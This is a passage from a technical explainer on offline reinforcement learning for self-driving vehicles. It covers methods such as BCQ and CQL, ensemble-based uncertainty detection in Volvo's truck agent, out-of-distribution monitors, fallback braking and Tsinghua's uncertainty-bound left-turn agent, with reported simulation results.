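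Expert data did not help because they contain almost nothing but good actions. They did not include the results of other actions, so the critic was not trained to give those actions low values. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar test, with scores scaled so that an expert gets about 100. With expert Hopper data, behavioural cloning scored 109.0 and a standard actor-critic method scored 0.7. For a simulated two-legged runner, the actor-critic method scored −1.9 on expert data but 53.0 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. For Hopper, though, the mixture raised its score only to 5.6. Recordings of competent human drivers are closer to the expert data than to the mixture, since they show few crashes and few of the actions that lead to them.

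Fujimoto and colleagues list three causes of extrapolation error. One is *absent data*. If the recordings contain nothing similar to a given state and action, the value estimate can be arbitrarily wrong.

Another cause is *model bias*, which arises when outcomes depend on chance and the recordings show too few of them. The tight lane change, for example, ends in a crash one time in 22. If recorded drivers tried it five times, there is a 79% chance that none of the five attempts ended in a crash. The manoeuvre would then look as good in the data as staying behind the lorry, and even a method that stores values in a table, without function approximation, would learn the wrong value.

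The remaining cause is *training mismatch*. The loss weights each situation by how often it occurs in the recordings, but the new policy may encounter quite different situations. Reweighting the recordings helps only if they contain those situations.

The problem is especially hard for a robot with continuous joint movements, which has infinitely many untried actions, but it also occurs when an agent chooses from a short list, as the Ford agent does. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) recorded 10 million steps of a partly trained agent playing Atari games. Many methods trained on these recordings produced agents that played worse than the recorded one.

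### Choosing only among familiar actions

The remedy in the Hopper paper is *batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ). It lets the agent choose only among actions that resemble the recorded ones:

1. A generative network, which has learned to imitate the recordings, proposes n actions that would be typical in the current state.
2. Another network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ, in the direction that raises its Q-value.
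3. The Q-network scores the adjusted proposals, and the agent takes the best one.

With n = 1 and Φ = 0 this is just behavioural cloning. With very large n and Φ it becomes ordinary Q-learning again, with all its errors. The training target uses the same restricted choice, so the values of unfamiliar actions no longer spread to other states. It also combines two Q-networks:

target = r + γ · max over i of [ λ · min Q(s′, aᵢ) + (1 − λ) · max Q(s′, aᵢ) ]

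Here aᵢ are the adjusted proposals, and the minimum and maximum run over the two networks. A λ close to 1 gives most weight to the lower estimate. The two networks tend to disagree in states with little data. This disagreement lowers the target, so the agent learns to avoid actions that lead to those states.

For a short list of actions, the Atari study uses a simpler rule. The generative network gives each action a probability G(a | s), and the agent may choose an action only if

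G(a | s) / max G(a′ | s) > τ

Suppose 60% of recorded drivers behind a slow lorry hold their speed, 39% brake gently and 1% cut into a tight gap. With τ = 0.3, the agent may hold its speed (ratio 1) or brake gently (0.65), but it may not cut in (0.017), however high the Q-value of that action.

On Hopper and similar robots, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the agent that generated the data in every test, and its value estimates were stable. Behavioural cloning did slightly better on expert data. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a version of BCQ that stores its values in a table does at least as well as the recorded policy from any recorded state, provided that the outcomes of actions are not random. Outcomes in traffic are partly random, and the proof does not cover neural networks.

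BCQ's filter is also a fitted function. Hard braking is rare in recordings, and if the generative network has not learned when drivers do it, the filter may exclude hard braking when the car needs it. Actions that are common in the recordings can also be dangerous. Many people drive too close to the car in front, so the filter will let the agent do the same. By contrast, SOAR-Flow, a lane-changing agent, can choose only provably safe actions.

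### Lowering the values of untried actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, leaves every action available but lowers the Q-values of those that the data do not support. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = α · E[ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ] + ½ · E[ ( Q(s, a_rec) − target )² ]

The sum runs over all actions a, a_rec is the recorded action, and E is the average over the recordings. The first part is a penalty, and α sets its strength. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some other action has a higher Q-value than the recorded one. The second part is the ordinary squared error.

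In the lorry example, suppose that the recorded drivers all stayed in lane, which is worth 10, and that the network wrongly values the tight lane change at 12. The penalty is log(e¹⁰ + e¹²) − 10, or about 2.1. Reducing it pushes the value of the lane change down and the value of staying in lane up, equally hard. The squared error keeps the value of staying in lane near its target, but it doesn't cover the lane change, which was never recorded, so the lane change's value falls. When that value reaches 5, the penalty is below 0.01 and the push is close to zero. CQL therefore acts most strongly on the unrecorded actions that the agent would otherwise choose.

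Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, there is a high probability that the policy's estimated value in the recorded states is no higher than its true value. Their proof covers tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but they left deep networks in general to future work. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimated value of a single action can still be too high.

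Their measurements on one set of Hopper data suggest that the method also works in practice. CQL's estimate was 7.5 points below the true value. Training two Q-networks and always using the lower estimate, a standard defence against overestimation, gave a value 26 trillion too high. With twenty networks, the estimate was still 885,000 too high.

### Tests in simulated traffic

Lin, Ding and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Ford reported an early driving test in *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2023). Their system is called FUSION. The data were 2,000 drives in the simulator MetaDrive, produced by a conventional driving model with varying degrees of aggressiveness. The agent had to reach a destination on six types of road, including roundabouts. Each collision or departure from the road brought a 1-point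 penalty and ended the drive, and driving faster than 40 km/h added smaller penalties at every step.

FUSION avoids the problem of overrated actions by not searching for the highest Q-value. Its transformer, a network that processes sequences, reads the recent states and actions along with two targets: the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. It then outputs the action that would typically follow in the recordings. Lin and colleagues also trained it to predict the next state, reward and cost, and to represent two situations as similar if they lead to similar rewards, costs and next states. This was meant to help it recognise a familiar problem in unfamiliar surroundings.

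They compared FUSION with several other methods, first in traffic like that in the data and then in traffic 1.5 times as dense. The other methods included a version of BCQ with a limit on cost and constrained penalised Q-learning (CPQ), which lowers the values of costly actions.

| Method | Success, usual traffic | Success, denser traffic | Cost, usual traffic | Cost, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
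| BCQ with cost limit | 79% | 39% | 0.89 | 6.22 |
| CPQ | 0% | 0% | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| FUSION | 90% | 82% | 0.52 | 0.90 |

BCQ's success rate halved in denser traffic, even with its filter still in place. Its cost rose sevenfold to 6.22. Most of that must come from speeding, because a crash ends the drive and adds only 1 point. CPQ had the lowest cost in dense traffic because it stayed near the starting point and never completed a drive.

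FUSION's result depended heavily on its extra training. In dense traffic, its success rate was 8% without the training on similar situations and 24% without the predictions. Lin and colleagues caution that the method needs recordings with good coverage and that MetaDrive is a fairly simple simulator.

Guillen-Perez used recordings of real traffic from a public Waymo data set of about 200,000 short scenes. In 1,000 new scenes, the best agent trained to imitate the recorded drivers collided in 31.1% and succeeded in 17.3%. A CQL agent with the same network design collided in 4.1% and succeeded in 54.4%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of CQL's pessimism, because the CQL agent also had a reward function that penalised getting too close to the car in front. In at least 41% of the scenes, the CQL agent failed without crashing or leaving the road.

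A second study by the same researcher shows what pessimism leaves unsolved. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, trained CQL agents that differed only in how often they saw each recorded moment. The agent that saw all moments equally often collided in 16.0% of 1,000 test scenes. For another agent, he first trained five simple imitation networks on different parts of the data, then showed the agent more of the moments where the five disagreed about what to do. It collided in 5.5%. (The two studies used different networks and rewards, so the 16.0% is not comparable with the 4.1% above.)

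In one test scene, the agent trained with equal sampling had to merge onto a highway and accelerated into a space that another car already occupied. Accelerating on a slip road is a familiar action. The agent probably failed because it had learned too little from the few recorded merges that resembled this one, and a penalty on unfamiliar actions does not correct that.

*DiDrive* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system of the same name that combines a filter like BCQ's with more careful value estimates. Its generator is a *diffusion model*, which turns random numbers into a plausible action in 15 steps. A diffusion model can represent several distinct options, such as yielding and overtaking, where a simpler model might produce a useless average of the two.

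During training, DiDrive gives each recorded action a weight that reflects how much more often a better policy would take it. These weights make the diffusion model favour the better recorded actions, so this step needs no values for unrecorded ones. Guo and colleagues also clip extreme errors in the value estimates, because a collision penalty of −100 among small everyday rewards made training unstable. While driving, the system generates 32 candidate actions and takes the one with the highest average score across 16 Q-networks. It can still choose an overrated action, but only from these 32 candidates, which resemble the recorded data.

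The training data were 1.1 million steps from one town in the CARLA simulator, 80% from expert policies and 20% from random exploration. The random exploration makes the task easier than learning from fleet recordings, which contain no deliberate mistakes. The table shows results from 100 test drives per setting, with 60 other vehicles. Diffusion-QL is an earlier diffusion method that relies on Q-values during training.

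| Method | Success, training town | Reward, training town | Success, new town | Reward, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 74% | 3,819 | 70% | 1,612 |
| Diffusion-QL | 77% | 3,426 | 66% | 3,011 |
| DiDrive | 85% | 4,296 | 81% | 4,085 |

When Guo and colleagues removed the weighting and the stabilised value estimates, DiDrive's success rate in the training town fell from 85% to 44%. This is good evidence that generating plausible actions is not enough by itself. DiDrive's lead over the other methods is less certain, because a difference of 8 points over 100 drives could be chance. Even the full system collided in 13% of drives in the training town, far too often for a real car.

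### When caution becomes the problem

DiDrive's tests count a drive as a success if the car avoids collisions and stays on the road for 1,000 steps, so a car that barely moves can succeed. The success rate therefore overstates how well CQL drove in the new town. It hardly fell there, while CQL's reward dropped by more than half and its average distance fell from 245 to 145 metres. Guo and colleagues describe CQL as overly timid on unfamiliar roads.

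This happens because CQL's penalty applies to all unrecorded actions, whether or not they are dangerous. If there had been a safe gap beside the lorry and no recorded driver had used it, CQL would have lowered the value of moving into it, as it did for the dangerous gap.

Underrating an action is hard to correct later. If a developer continues training the agent in a simulator after it has learned from recordings, the agent tries actions it overrates, and the results correct their estimated values. But it avoids actions it underrates, so those estimates stay too low unless it also explores at random.

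In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the ego vehicle had to get past a slow "trap" vehicle. A CQL agent learned from recordings of a rule-based controller that got past it every time, but the agent followed the slow vehicle at a safe distance and had a success rate of 0%. The paper attributes this to excessive conservatism, which discouraged the exploration the agent needed to learn to overtake. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that stayed close to the recorded behavior should have got past too.

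Researchers are still working out how pessimistic value estimates should be. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep CQL's penalty but calculate the target from several consecutive recorded steps instead of one, which ties the values more closely to what happened in the recordings. They report that this reduces excessive pessimism, outperforms single-step methods on standard robot tasks, and helps agents that go on to learn by interaction.

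### Situations that other road users create

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. A conservative agent is safer because it is less likely to enter states it knows little about, but a car on the road "cannot control the encountered driving cases", so it will still meet such states and be at risk in them. Unlike a robot alone in a room, which can stay where it has data, a car driving exactly as the recorded drivers did can still meet someone coming the wrong way down the motorway.

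BCQ and CQL were designed to handle unfamiliar actions in familiar states, rather than unfamiliar states. CQL's penalty lowers Q-values only in recorded states. In a new state, the network extrapolates from those values, and its ranking of actions may be wrong again. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may perform worse if the states it meets in use differ in this way. BCQ's generative network also extrapolates. In the case of the oncoming car, it may well propose holding the lane at constant speed, because motorway drivers nearly always do that.

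The tests in simulated traffic support the objection, but they cover only mild changes. Traffic 1.5 times as dense halved BCQ's success rate, while FUSION lost 8 points. DiDrive lost 4 points in a new town with the same number of vehicles. Neither study tested a situation as strange as a car driving the wrong way.

An agent in such a situation would at least need to detect it, so that it could slow down or hand over control. A CQL agent cannot detect it from its Q-values. Differences between the outputs of DiDrive's 16 Q-networks might reveal it, but DiDrive uses only the average output.

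## Volvo's truck agent: detecting unfamiliar traffic by disagreement between networks

DiDrive averages away the differences between its 16 Q-networks, but an agent can use such differences as a warning. Networks trained separately on the same task usually give similar Q-values for traffic that was common in training, but their values often differ for less familiar traffic. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used this disagreement to decide when a driving agent should not take the action with the highest Q-value. All three worked at Chalmers University of Technology, and Hoel and Laine also worked for the truck maker Volvo.

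The agent controls a 16-metre truck and trailer with a top speed of 25 m/s on a simulated one-way highway with three lanes. Each episode adds 25 cars with desired speeds between 15 and 35 m/s, the slower ones ahead of the truck and the faster ones behind it. Once per second the agent chooses among ten actions. Nine combine a lane choice (stay, left, right) with an acceleration of −1, 0 or 1 m/s², and the tenth is hard braking in lane at 4 m/s².

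The agent earns at most 1 point per step, and less when it drives more slowly. It receives a 10-point penalty for colliding, driving too close to another vehicle, or forcing one to brake hard. A collision also ends the episode, so the agent loses all later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, those rewards can add up to almost 100 points, far more than the penalty.

### Ten networks with fixed random parts

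The agent has ten Q-networks, which start from different random weights. Each network stores each new experience with probability one half, so the ten train on different but overlapping samples of the same driving. Statisticians call this kind of resampling the *bootstrap*, which is unrelated to the bootstrapping in the deadly triad. In each training episode, one network picked at random chooses all the actions, which replaces the usual random exploration.

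Training the networks on different samples may not be enough to make them disagree about unfamiliar states. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that has never received a reward. All the networks in its ensemble may learn to output zero everywhere, so they agree even about states that the agent has never visited.

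Osband and colleagues' remedy is to add a second network to each member of the ensemble:

Q_k(s, a) = f(s, a; θ_k) + β · p(s, a; θ̂_k)

Here k indexes the members and f is an ordinary trainable network. The *prior network* p has random weights that never change, and β sets how much p contributes (50 for the truck agent). Training adjusts f so that the sum of the two parts fits the targets.

Suppose the correct Q-value in a familiar state is 80. If the prior contributes +15 in one member and −10 in another, training moves their trainable parts to 65 and 90, so both sums are 80. In an unfamiliar state the priors contribute other random amounts, say −20 and +5, and the trainable parts had no data from which to learn to cancel them. If those parts still output 65 and 90, the two Q-values are 45 and 95.

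Osband and colleagues proved that for linear models with normally distributed errors, this method gives exactly the uncertainty that follows from probability theory. For deep networks, their evidence is experimental, and the spread between the networks' outputs depends on how the trainable parts extrapolate.

Each member also calculates its training targets from its own Q-values, so disagreement about a state spreads back to the actions that lead to it, just as overestimates do.

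### Rejecting actions with a large spread

Hoel and colleagues measure disagreement about an action by the *coefficient of variation*:

c_v = standard deviation of the ten Q-values / their mean

After about four million training steps, the disagreement value for the chosen action had settled at around 0.01 in ordinary traffic, with little variation, so the researchers set a limit of 0.02. When the trained agent drives, it discards every action above the limit and takes the remaining action with the highest mean Q-value. If no action remains, it falls back to staying in its lane and braking at 4 m/s².

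The table shows an invented example with five networks instead of ten. The truck is behind a slow car, and another car is approaching fast in the left lane.

| Action | Q-values | Mean | Standard deviation | c_v | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change left | 84, 88, 90, 92, 96 | 90 | 4.0 | 0.044 | no |
| Stay, keep speed | 82, 84, 85, 86, 88 | 85 | 2.0 | 0.024 | no |
| Stay, brake gently | 79, 80, 80, 80, 81 | 80 | 0.6 | 0.008 | yes |

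The limit makes the agent brake gently instead of changing lane, although gentle braking has the lowest mean of the three actions. If the networks had disagreed too much about every action, the truck would have braked hard. The agent takes this fallback without checking how much the networks disagree about it, so the method relies on hard braking being safe.

### Oncoming, stationary and speeding vehicles

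In ordinary traffic, both the ensemble and a plain double deep Q-network learned to complete 100 test episodes without a collision, though the plain agent had occasional collisions later in training. Hoel and colleagues ran these tests without the limit of 0.02, then switched it on and tested the trained ensemble in situations that had never occurred in training.

With an oncoming vehicle, the coefficient of variation was consistently above 0.2, ten times the limit. This should be the easiest of the tests to detect as unfamiliar, because the agent was trained only on a one-way road.

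In another test, a car stood still in the truck's lane, 300 metres ahead, while slower vehicles in the middle lane blocked a lane change. The truck was driving at 25 metres per second, and no car in training had a desired speed below 15. The plain agent braked too late to avoid a collision. While the truck was still far away, the ensemble gave its highest Q-value to keeping the current speed, which would also have ended in a crash. But as soon as the stationary car came within the 200-metre sensor range, the coefficient of variation rose above 0.02 and the truck braked hard. Stopping from that speed at 4 m/s² takes about 78 metres, well under the distance available.

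In the last test, a car approached from behind in the left lane at 55 metres per second, while a slow vehicle ahead gave the truck a reason to overtake. The plain agent moved left, and the fast car could not brake in time. The ensemble also gave its highest Q-values to changing lane, but the coefficient of variation for those actions was above 0.025, which exceeded the agent's limit, so the agent rejected them. It chose to brake gently in its lane, which had a coefficient of about 0.015. Once the fast car had passed, the coefficient for changing lane fell below the limit and the truck overtook.

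In both tests the ensemble ranked a dangerous action highest, as the plain agent did. Averaging ten networks had not corrected the approximation error, and only the limit on disagreement prevented the crash. In the speeding test, the agent might have accepted the lane change with a limit of 0.03, while a limit of 0.01 would have made it reject the gentle braking that kept it safe, along with a large share of its decisions in ordinary traffic.

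These tests also used only a few chosen scenarios, so they show that disagreement between the networks can reveal unfamiliar traffic, but not how often it does.

### Rare events at an intersection

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) applied the same method to a car crossing one or two streams of traffic. The agent chose four times per second whether to take way, give way or follow one of up to four other vehicles. In training, those vehicles had desired speeds of 8 to 12 metres per second, and a quarter of them stopped at the intersection.

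The coefficient of variation in familiar traffic averaged 0.04 here, with a 99th percentile of 0.15, so Hoel and colleagues set the limit at 0.2. That is ten times the highway limit, and an oncoming vehicle on the highway would barely have exceeded it. Developers therefore have to find a new limit for each agent and task, partly because the measure divides the standard deviation of the Q-values by their mean. A standard deviation of 2 gives a coefficient of 0.02 when the mean is 100 but 0.2 when it is 10, and a mean near zero can make almost any action look uncertain.

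The trained ensemble still had occasional collisions in familiar traffic. In one of them, the agent braked too late to stop before the intersection, and the disagreement rose sharply while it was making this mistake. When Hoel and colleagues applied the limit to all 100 test episodes, no collisions remained. (With 100 episodes, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%.)

They explain that rare events seldom contribute to training, so the trainable networks do not learn to cancel their priors in those states. The method can therefore flag some rare situations that a Q-network fits poorly, even if they lie within the range of the training data.

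They then raised the speed of the other vehicles to as much as 20 metres per second. Both the plain agent and the ensemble had Q-values that favoured crossing ahead of a car at that speed, and both would have hit it. With the limit in place, the ensemble braked in time. Across the speeds tested, the limit prevented most but not all collisions, and the agent used the fallback more often as the traffic got faster.

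The fallback in this study could brake at up to 10 m/s², compared with 5 m/s² for ordinary actions. A good car can reach about 10 m/s² at most on dry asphalt, so the agent would need earlier warnings to do as well on a wet road.

### Adding the uncertainty that comes from chance

Disagreement between networks measures only epistemic uncertainty. If all ten networks had been trained on enough lane changes into the tight gap beside the lorry, they would all estimate the manoeuvre's value at 5, and the manoeuvre would pass any limit on disagreement despite the risk of a crash.

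Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, therefore trained each member of the ensemble to estimate the whole distribution of returns. Each network receives an extra input τ between 0 and 1 and outputs the return at that point of the distribution. At τ = 0.1, it outputs the return that separates the worst tenth of outcomes from the rest. The agent measures aleatoric uncertainty by how much the return varies with τ. To measure epistemic uncertainty, it averages the returns over τ within each network and compares the ten averages.

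An agent with such a distribution can also be trained to avoid risk. Instead of the average return, it maximises the *conditional value at risk*, the average of the worst fraction α of returns:

CVaR_α(Z) = E[ Z_τ ], with τ drawn uniformly between 0 and α

In the lorry example, a successful lane change returns 10 and a crash −100, while staying in lane always returns 10. The conditional value at risk is then:

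| α | Stay in lane | Change lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −40 |

A lower α makes a rare crash count for more without a larger crash penalty, which could disrupt training.

They tested this with a 12-metre truck that had to yield at an intersection with blocked views. The simulated cars ignored the truck, so collisions were more frequent than in real traffic and differences between agents were easier to see. When traffic was sparse, an agent trained on the average return drove through at full speed and collided in 10.8% of test episodes. With α = 0.5, the agent approached slowly enough to stop and collided in 0.1%, but its average crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

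The faster agent's estimated distribution already included a small chance of a collision, so approximation error was not the main cause of its crashes. The designers had set the reward for crossing and the penalty for crashing at 10 points each, which made the small risk of a collision worth taking.

Results in dense traffic of the kind seen in training were as follows:

| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
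|---|---|---|
| Plain deep Q-network | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ten networks with priors, no limit | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| Ensemble quantile networks, no limit | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| The same, with a limit on aleatoric uncertainty | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| The same, with limits on both kinds | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Adding the epistemic limit removed the last collisions, with a delay of less than two seconds. The limits in this study apply to the variance itself, not to its ratio to the mean. This avoids the problem with means near zero, but it makes the right limit depend on the size of the rewards.

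To test traffic outside the training distribution, Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed of the crossing cars in stages from 15 to 25 metres per second. The truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not affect the result. Without a limit on the agent's epistemic uncertainty, collisions increased significantly with speed. In one episode, the agent drove out in front of a car approaching at 23 metres per second. A strict limit reduced collisions to almost zero, but the truck more often failed to cross within the 100 seconds allowed.

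Detection depended on the number of networks and the strength of their priors. In familiar traffic neither mattered much, and even an ensemble without priors collided less often than the plain agent, in 3.0% of episodes. In faster traffic, ensembles with too few networks or weak priors missed dangerous situations. A developer who chose these settings based on the agent's performance in familiar traffic could therefore end up with a poor detector and not notice.

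### When the networks agree and are wrong

The networks in an ensemble learn from the same drives and receive the same inputs, so they can make the same mistake. Unfamiliar traffic that differs only moderately from the training data is probably the hardest to detect, because the random priors cause little disagreement between the networks in such traffic. The highway tests fit this explanation, since oncoming traffic produced about eight times as much disagreement as the car at 55 metres per second.

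The networks may also agree because none of them receives the relevant information. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) describes a driving agent with an ensemble of networks that predicts what its sensors will detect next. If a vehicle is hidden and the visible traffic is simple, the networks may agree even though the situation is dangerous.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes a similar problem in networks that forecast the paths of other vehicles. In unfamiliar traffic, the forecasts often still look plausible and the reported uncertainty does not rise, even though accuracy has fallen sharply.

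Recent tests suggest that disagreement is a useful but incomplete warning. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined about 700,000 frames of driving in the CARLA simulator. High disagreement about speed was very rare and clustered near intersections and bends. The peaks occurred where the test routes included deliberately difficult scenarios. Peaks therefore tend to mark hard situations, but these results don't show how many hard situations produced no peak.

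In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg found that the most uncertain simulated drivers failed 14.8 times as often as the least uncertain. They counted a collision, leaving the road or not finishing as a failure.

This ratio is large, but it would not make a good trigger for emergency braking. In the main test, at most 3.6% of their drivers failed in any of these ways. Even if all the failures had been among the most uncertain tenth of drivers, nearly two thirds of that tenth would not have failed.

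Marvi and colleagues also used a measure that takes less computation than an ensemble. They ran one network five times with random parts of it switched off, which is called *dropout*, and compared the outputs. Osband and colleagues proved that the spread from dropout stays the same if every training example appears twice, or a thousand times, so it is a poor measure of how much experience an estimate is based on.

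*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for ensembles as drivers in a CARLA test. The agents learned to cross intersections using camera and laser data, then had to cross three that were not in the training set. The table shows their collision rates, out of a maximum of 1.0, at three traffic densities.

| Agent | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
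|---|---|---|---|
| Single quantile network | 24.8% | 47.2% | 53.8% |
| Ensemble of quantile networks | 27.2% | 45.1% | 48.5% |
| Priority-based agent | 17.5% | 31.4% | 35.3% |

The results for the ensemble varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, so it was not clearly better than a single network. The priority-based agent estimates separate returns for safety, progress and other goals, and compares actions on safety first. When Abouelazm and colleagues made it compare actions by conditional value at risk instead of their own measure, its collision rate rose to between 45% and 74%. This does not contradict the 2021 results, since Hoel and colleagues used conditional value at risk to train an agent with a single reward, and Abouelazm and colleagues did not use disagreement to trigger a fallback. But both this test and the highway tests indicate that several networks do not by themselves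 correct a wrong ranking of actions.

### Unfamiliar traffic that is not dangerous

An agent can also be too cautious, because many unfamiliar situations are harmless. Lin, Dutta and colleagues showed this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), using a standard exercise in which a network balances a pole on a moving cart. When they changed gravity or the pole's length or mass, the motion often became very different from anything in training, but the network still kept the pole upright in many of these cases.

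They therefore built a monitor that predicts danger directly. It forecasts the positions of all vehicles five steps ahead, calculates the distance to the nearest one, and subtracts a safety distance of 5.4 metres. It raises an alarm if the result is smaller than an allowance for forecasting errors. Using a method called *adaptive conformal prediction*, it increases this allowance when recent forecasts have been too optimistic and reduces it when they have been too cautious.

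Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated race car whose driving policy was learned with one other vehicle on the track. The table gives results with up to five other vehicles. *Recall* is the share of dangerous approaches that the monitor predicted, and *precision* is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 0.82 | 0.71 |
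| With adaptive allowance | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| With allowance and retraining | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The full monitor missed 2% of the dangerous approaches and usually raised the alarm almost the maximum five steps ahead, but about four in ten alarms were false. The last row also includes the effect of retraining the forecaster on stretches of driving where its errors had been large, so it does not measure performance in a first encounter with heavier traffic.

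With the settings used here, the method guarantees that the allowance covers the forecasting error about 90% of the time over a long period, however much the traffic changes. This is an average, so the remaining 10% could include the seconds before a crash. The monitor also assumes perfect knowledge of where the other vehicles are, which a real car does not have.

*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) instead looks for a lasting change in forecasting errors. Guo and Su note that errors on real driving data switch between a low and a high level as the traffic changes, so a single limit does not fit both. Their monitor identifies the current level, adjusts its limit to match and adds up evidence over time. They report faster detection with fewer false alarms. Their 2026 version adds mathematical guarantees on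 the detection delay and the rate of false alarms. Some delay is unavoidable because a forecasting error becomes visible only after the other vehicle has moved.

### When hard braking is the wrong response

Detecting an unfamiliar situation helps only if the agent then does something safer. Braking hard is suitable when a car is stopped ahead, but not in every unfamiliar situation. Hoel and colleagues reported that an oncoming vehicle caused strong disagreement between the networks, but they did not report that the truck avoided the vehicle.

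Suppose the vehicle approaches in the truck's lane, both are driving at 25 metres per second, and the truck brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as they are 200 metres apart. If the other driver does nothing, the two vehicles collide after five seconds. The truck has slowed to 5 metres per second by then, so their combined speed is 30 metres per second instead of 50. The truck would have to leave the lane to avoid the crash, and the fallback does not allow this.

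Sudden braking also endangers the traffic behind. If the driver of a following truck brakes just as hard but 1.5 seconds later, that truck needs a gap of at least 37.5 metres at this speed. False alarms would create this risk for no benefit. If the situation remains unfamiliar, the agent repeats the fallback every second until the truck stops in a lane of moving traffic.

The 2021 intersection agent has a slightly better fallback. It stops only if it can do so before the intersection, because stopping in the middle could cause more collisions. If it is too late to stop, the agent follows its own recommendation, and from then on the limit has no effect, even if the networks disagree completely.

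Some alternatives to a single braking rule use uncertainty more gradually. Hoel and colleagues suggest passing a continuous confidence score to a more advanced safety function. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and uses the total to adjust a slack term in the vehicle's control. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble to determine when a learning agent asks an expert for advice.

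None of the Volvo studies used a real truck. In *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), his doctoral thesis, Hoel assumes that a separate safety layer always monitors the agent's decisions, and leaves open whether a learning-based method can guarantee safety. He and his colleagues also expected that a real vehicle would need a more advanced fallback than the ones they tested. One candidate is a complete conventional driving policy, which can steer and yield as well as brake. A left-turning agent from Tsinghua University uses such a policy when its ensemble does not sufficiently support the learned action.

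## Tsinghua's left-turn agent: handing control to a baseline planner

Zhou and colleagues aimed for the Tsinghua agent, which combines a learned policy with a conventional planner, to do at least as well in every situation as the planner would alone. They call the method *uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning*.

They tested it in the CARLA simulator at a T-junction without traffic lights, where the ego vehicle had to turn left through traffic from both directions. Their conventional planner, the baseline policy, generates seven possible paths ten times a second. It predicts other vehicles' movements with a simple model, such as constant speed in a straight line, and discards any path that would lead to a collision. It then takes the remaining path with the lowest cost, or brakes if none remains.

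The learned agent chooses from the same seven paths and the braking option, but without the collision check. It can therefore use gaps that the planner would reject, some of which are too small. The agent earns 1 point for completing the turn and nothing if it crashes or gets stuck. With a discount factor of 0.995, its Q-values are roughly probabilities of completing the turn.

### Two sources of disagreement

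Like the truck agent, this one has ten Q-networks. Zhou and colleagues distinguish two reasons why their Q-values may be wrong.

One problem is too little data. The Tsinghua agent estimates its effect with the bootstrap, as the truck agent does, but each of its ten networks trains on each new experience with probability 0.8. If the agent has met a situation hundreds of times, all ten networks train on a similar mix of outcomes, but if it has met the situation only a few times, the only crash may be in some networks' data and not in others', so the networks learn different values.

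The other reason is poor fit, which means that a network has not yet learned what its data show. The ten networks start from different random weights, so their outputs differ at first. Training moves each network's outputs towards the values its own data support. Where training is incomplete, some of the initial differences remain.

This distinction explains the design, but the agent cannot measure the two effects separately because the same ten outputs reflect both. The agent also lacks the truck agent's fixed prior networks, so in situations missing from the data, any disagreement among the outputs comes only from the starting weights.

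In three example situations, the variance of the ten Q-values was 0.005 after 431 training updates, 0.013 after 38 updates and 0.017 after none. The variance was higher with less training, as it should be, but the last two values are so close that a limit on variance alone might not separate a situation with little training from one with none.

### When the learned policy may act

The system compares each action with the one that the baseline would take. A network votes for an action if it gives that action a higher Q-value than the baseline's, and the action with the most votes becomes the learned policy's proposal. The car carries out the proposal only if it meets three conditions:

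- Its mean Q-value is at least as high as that of the baseline's action.
- The share of networks voting for it is above a set threshold.
- Both the proposal and the baseline's action have had a minimum number of training updates near the current state.

For the last condition, Zhou and colleagues divide the range of each state variable into ten intervals and count the updates in each resulting cell. This restores the visit count that a table would have provided. However, the count includes repeated updates from the same experience, so a cell can reach a minimum of 50 if the agent replays a single recorded moment 50 times.

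The table gives an invented example in which the baseline would keep the car waiting at the junction.

| Action | Q-values of the ten networks | Mean | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
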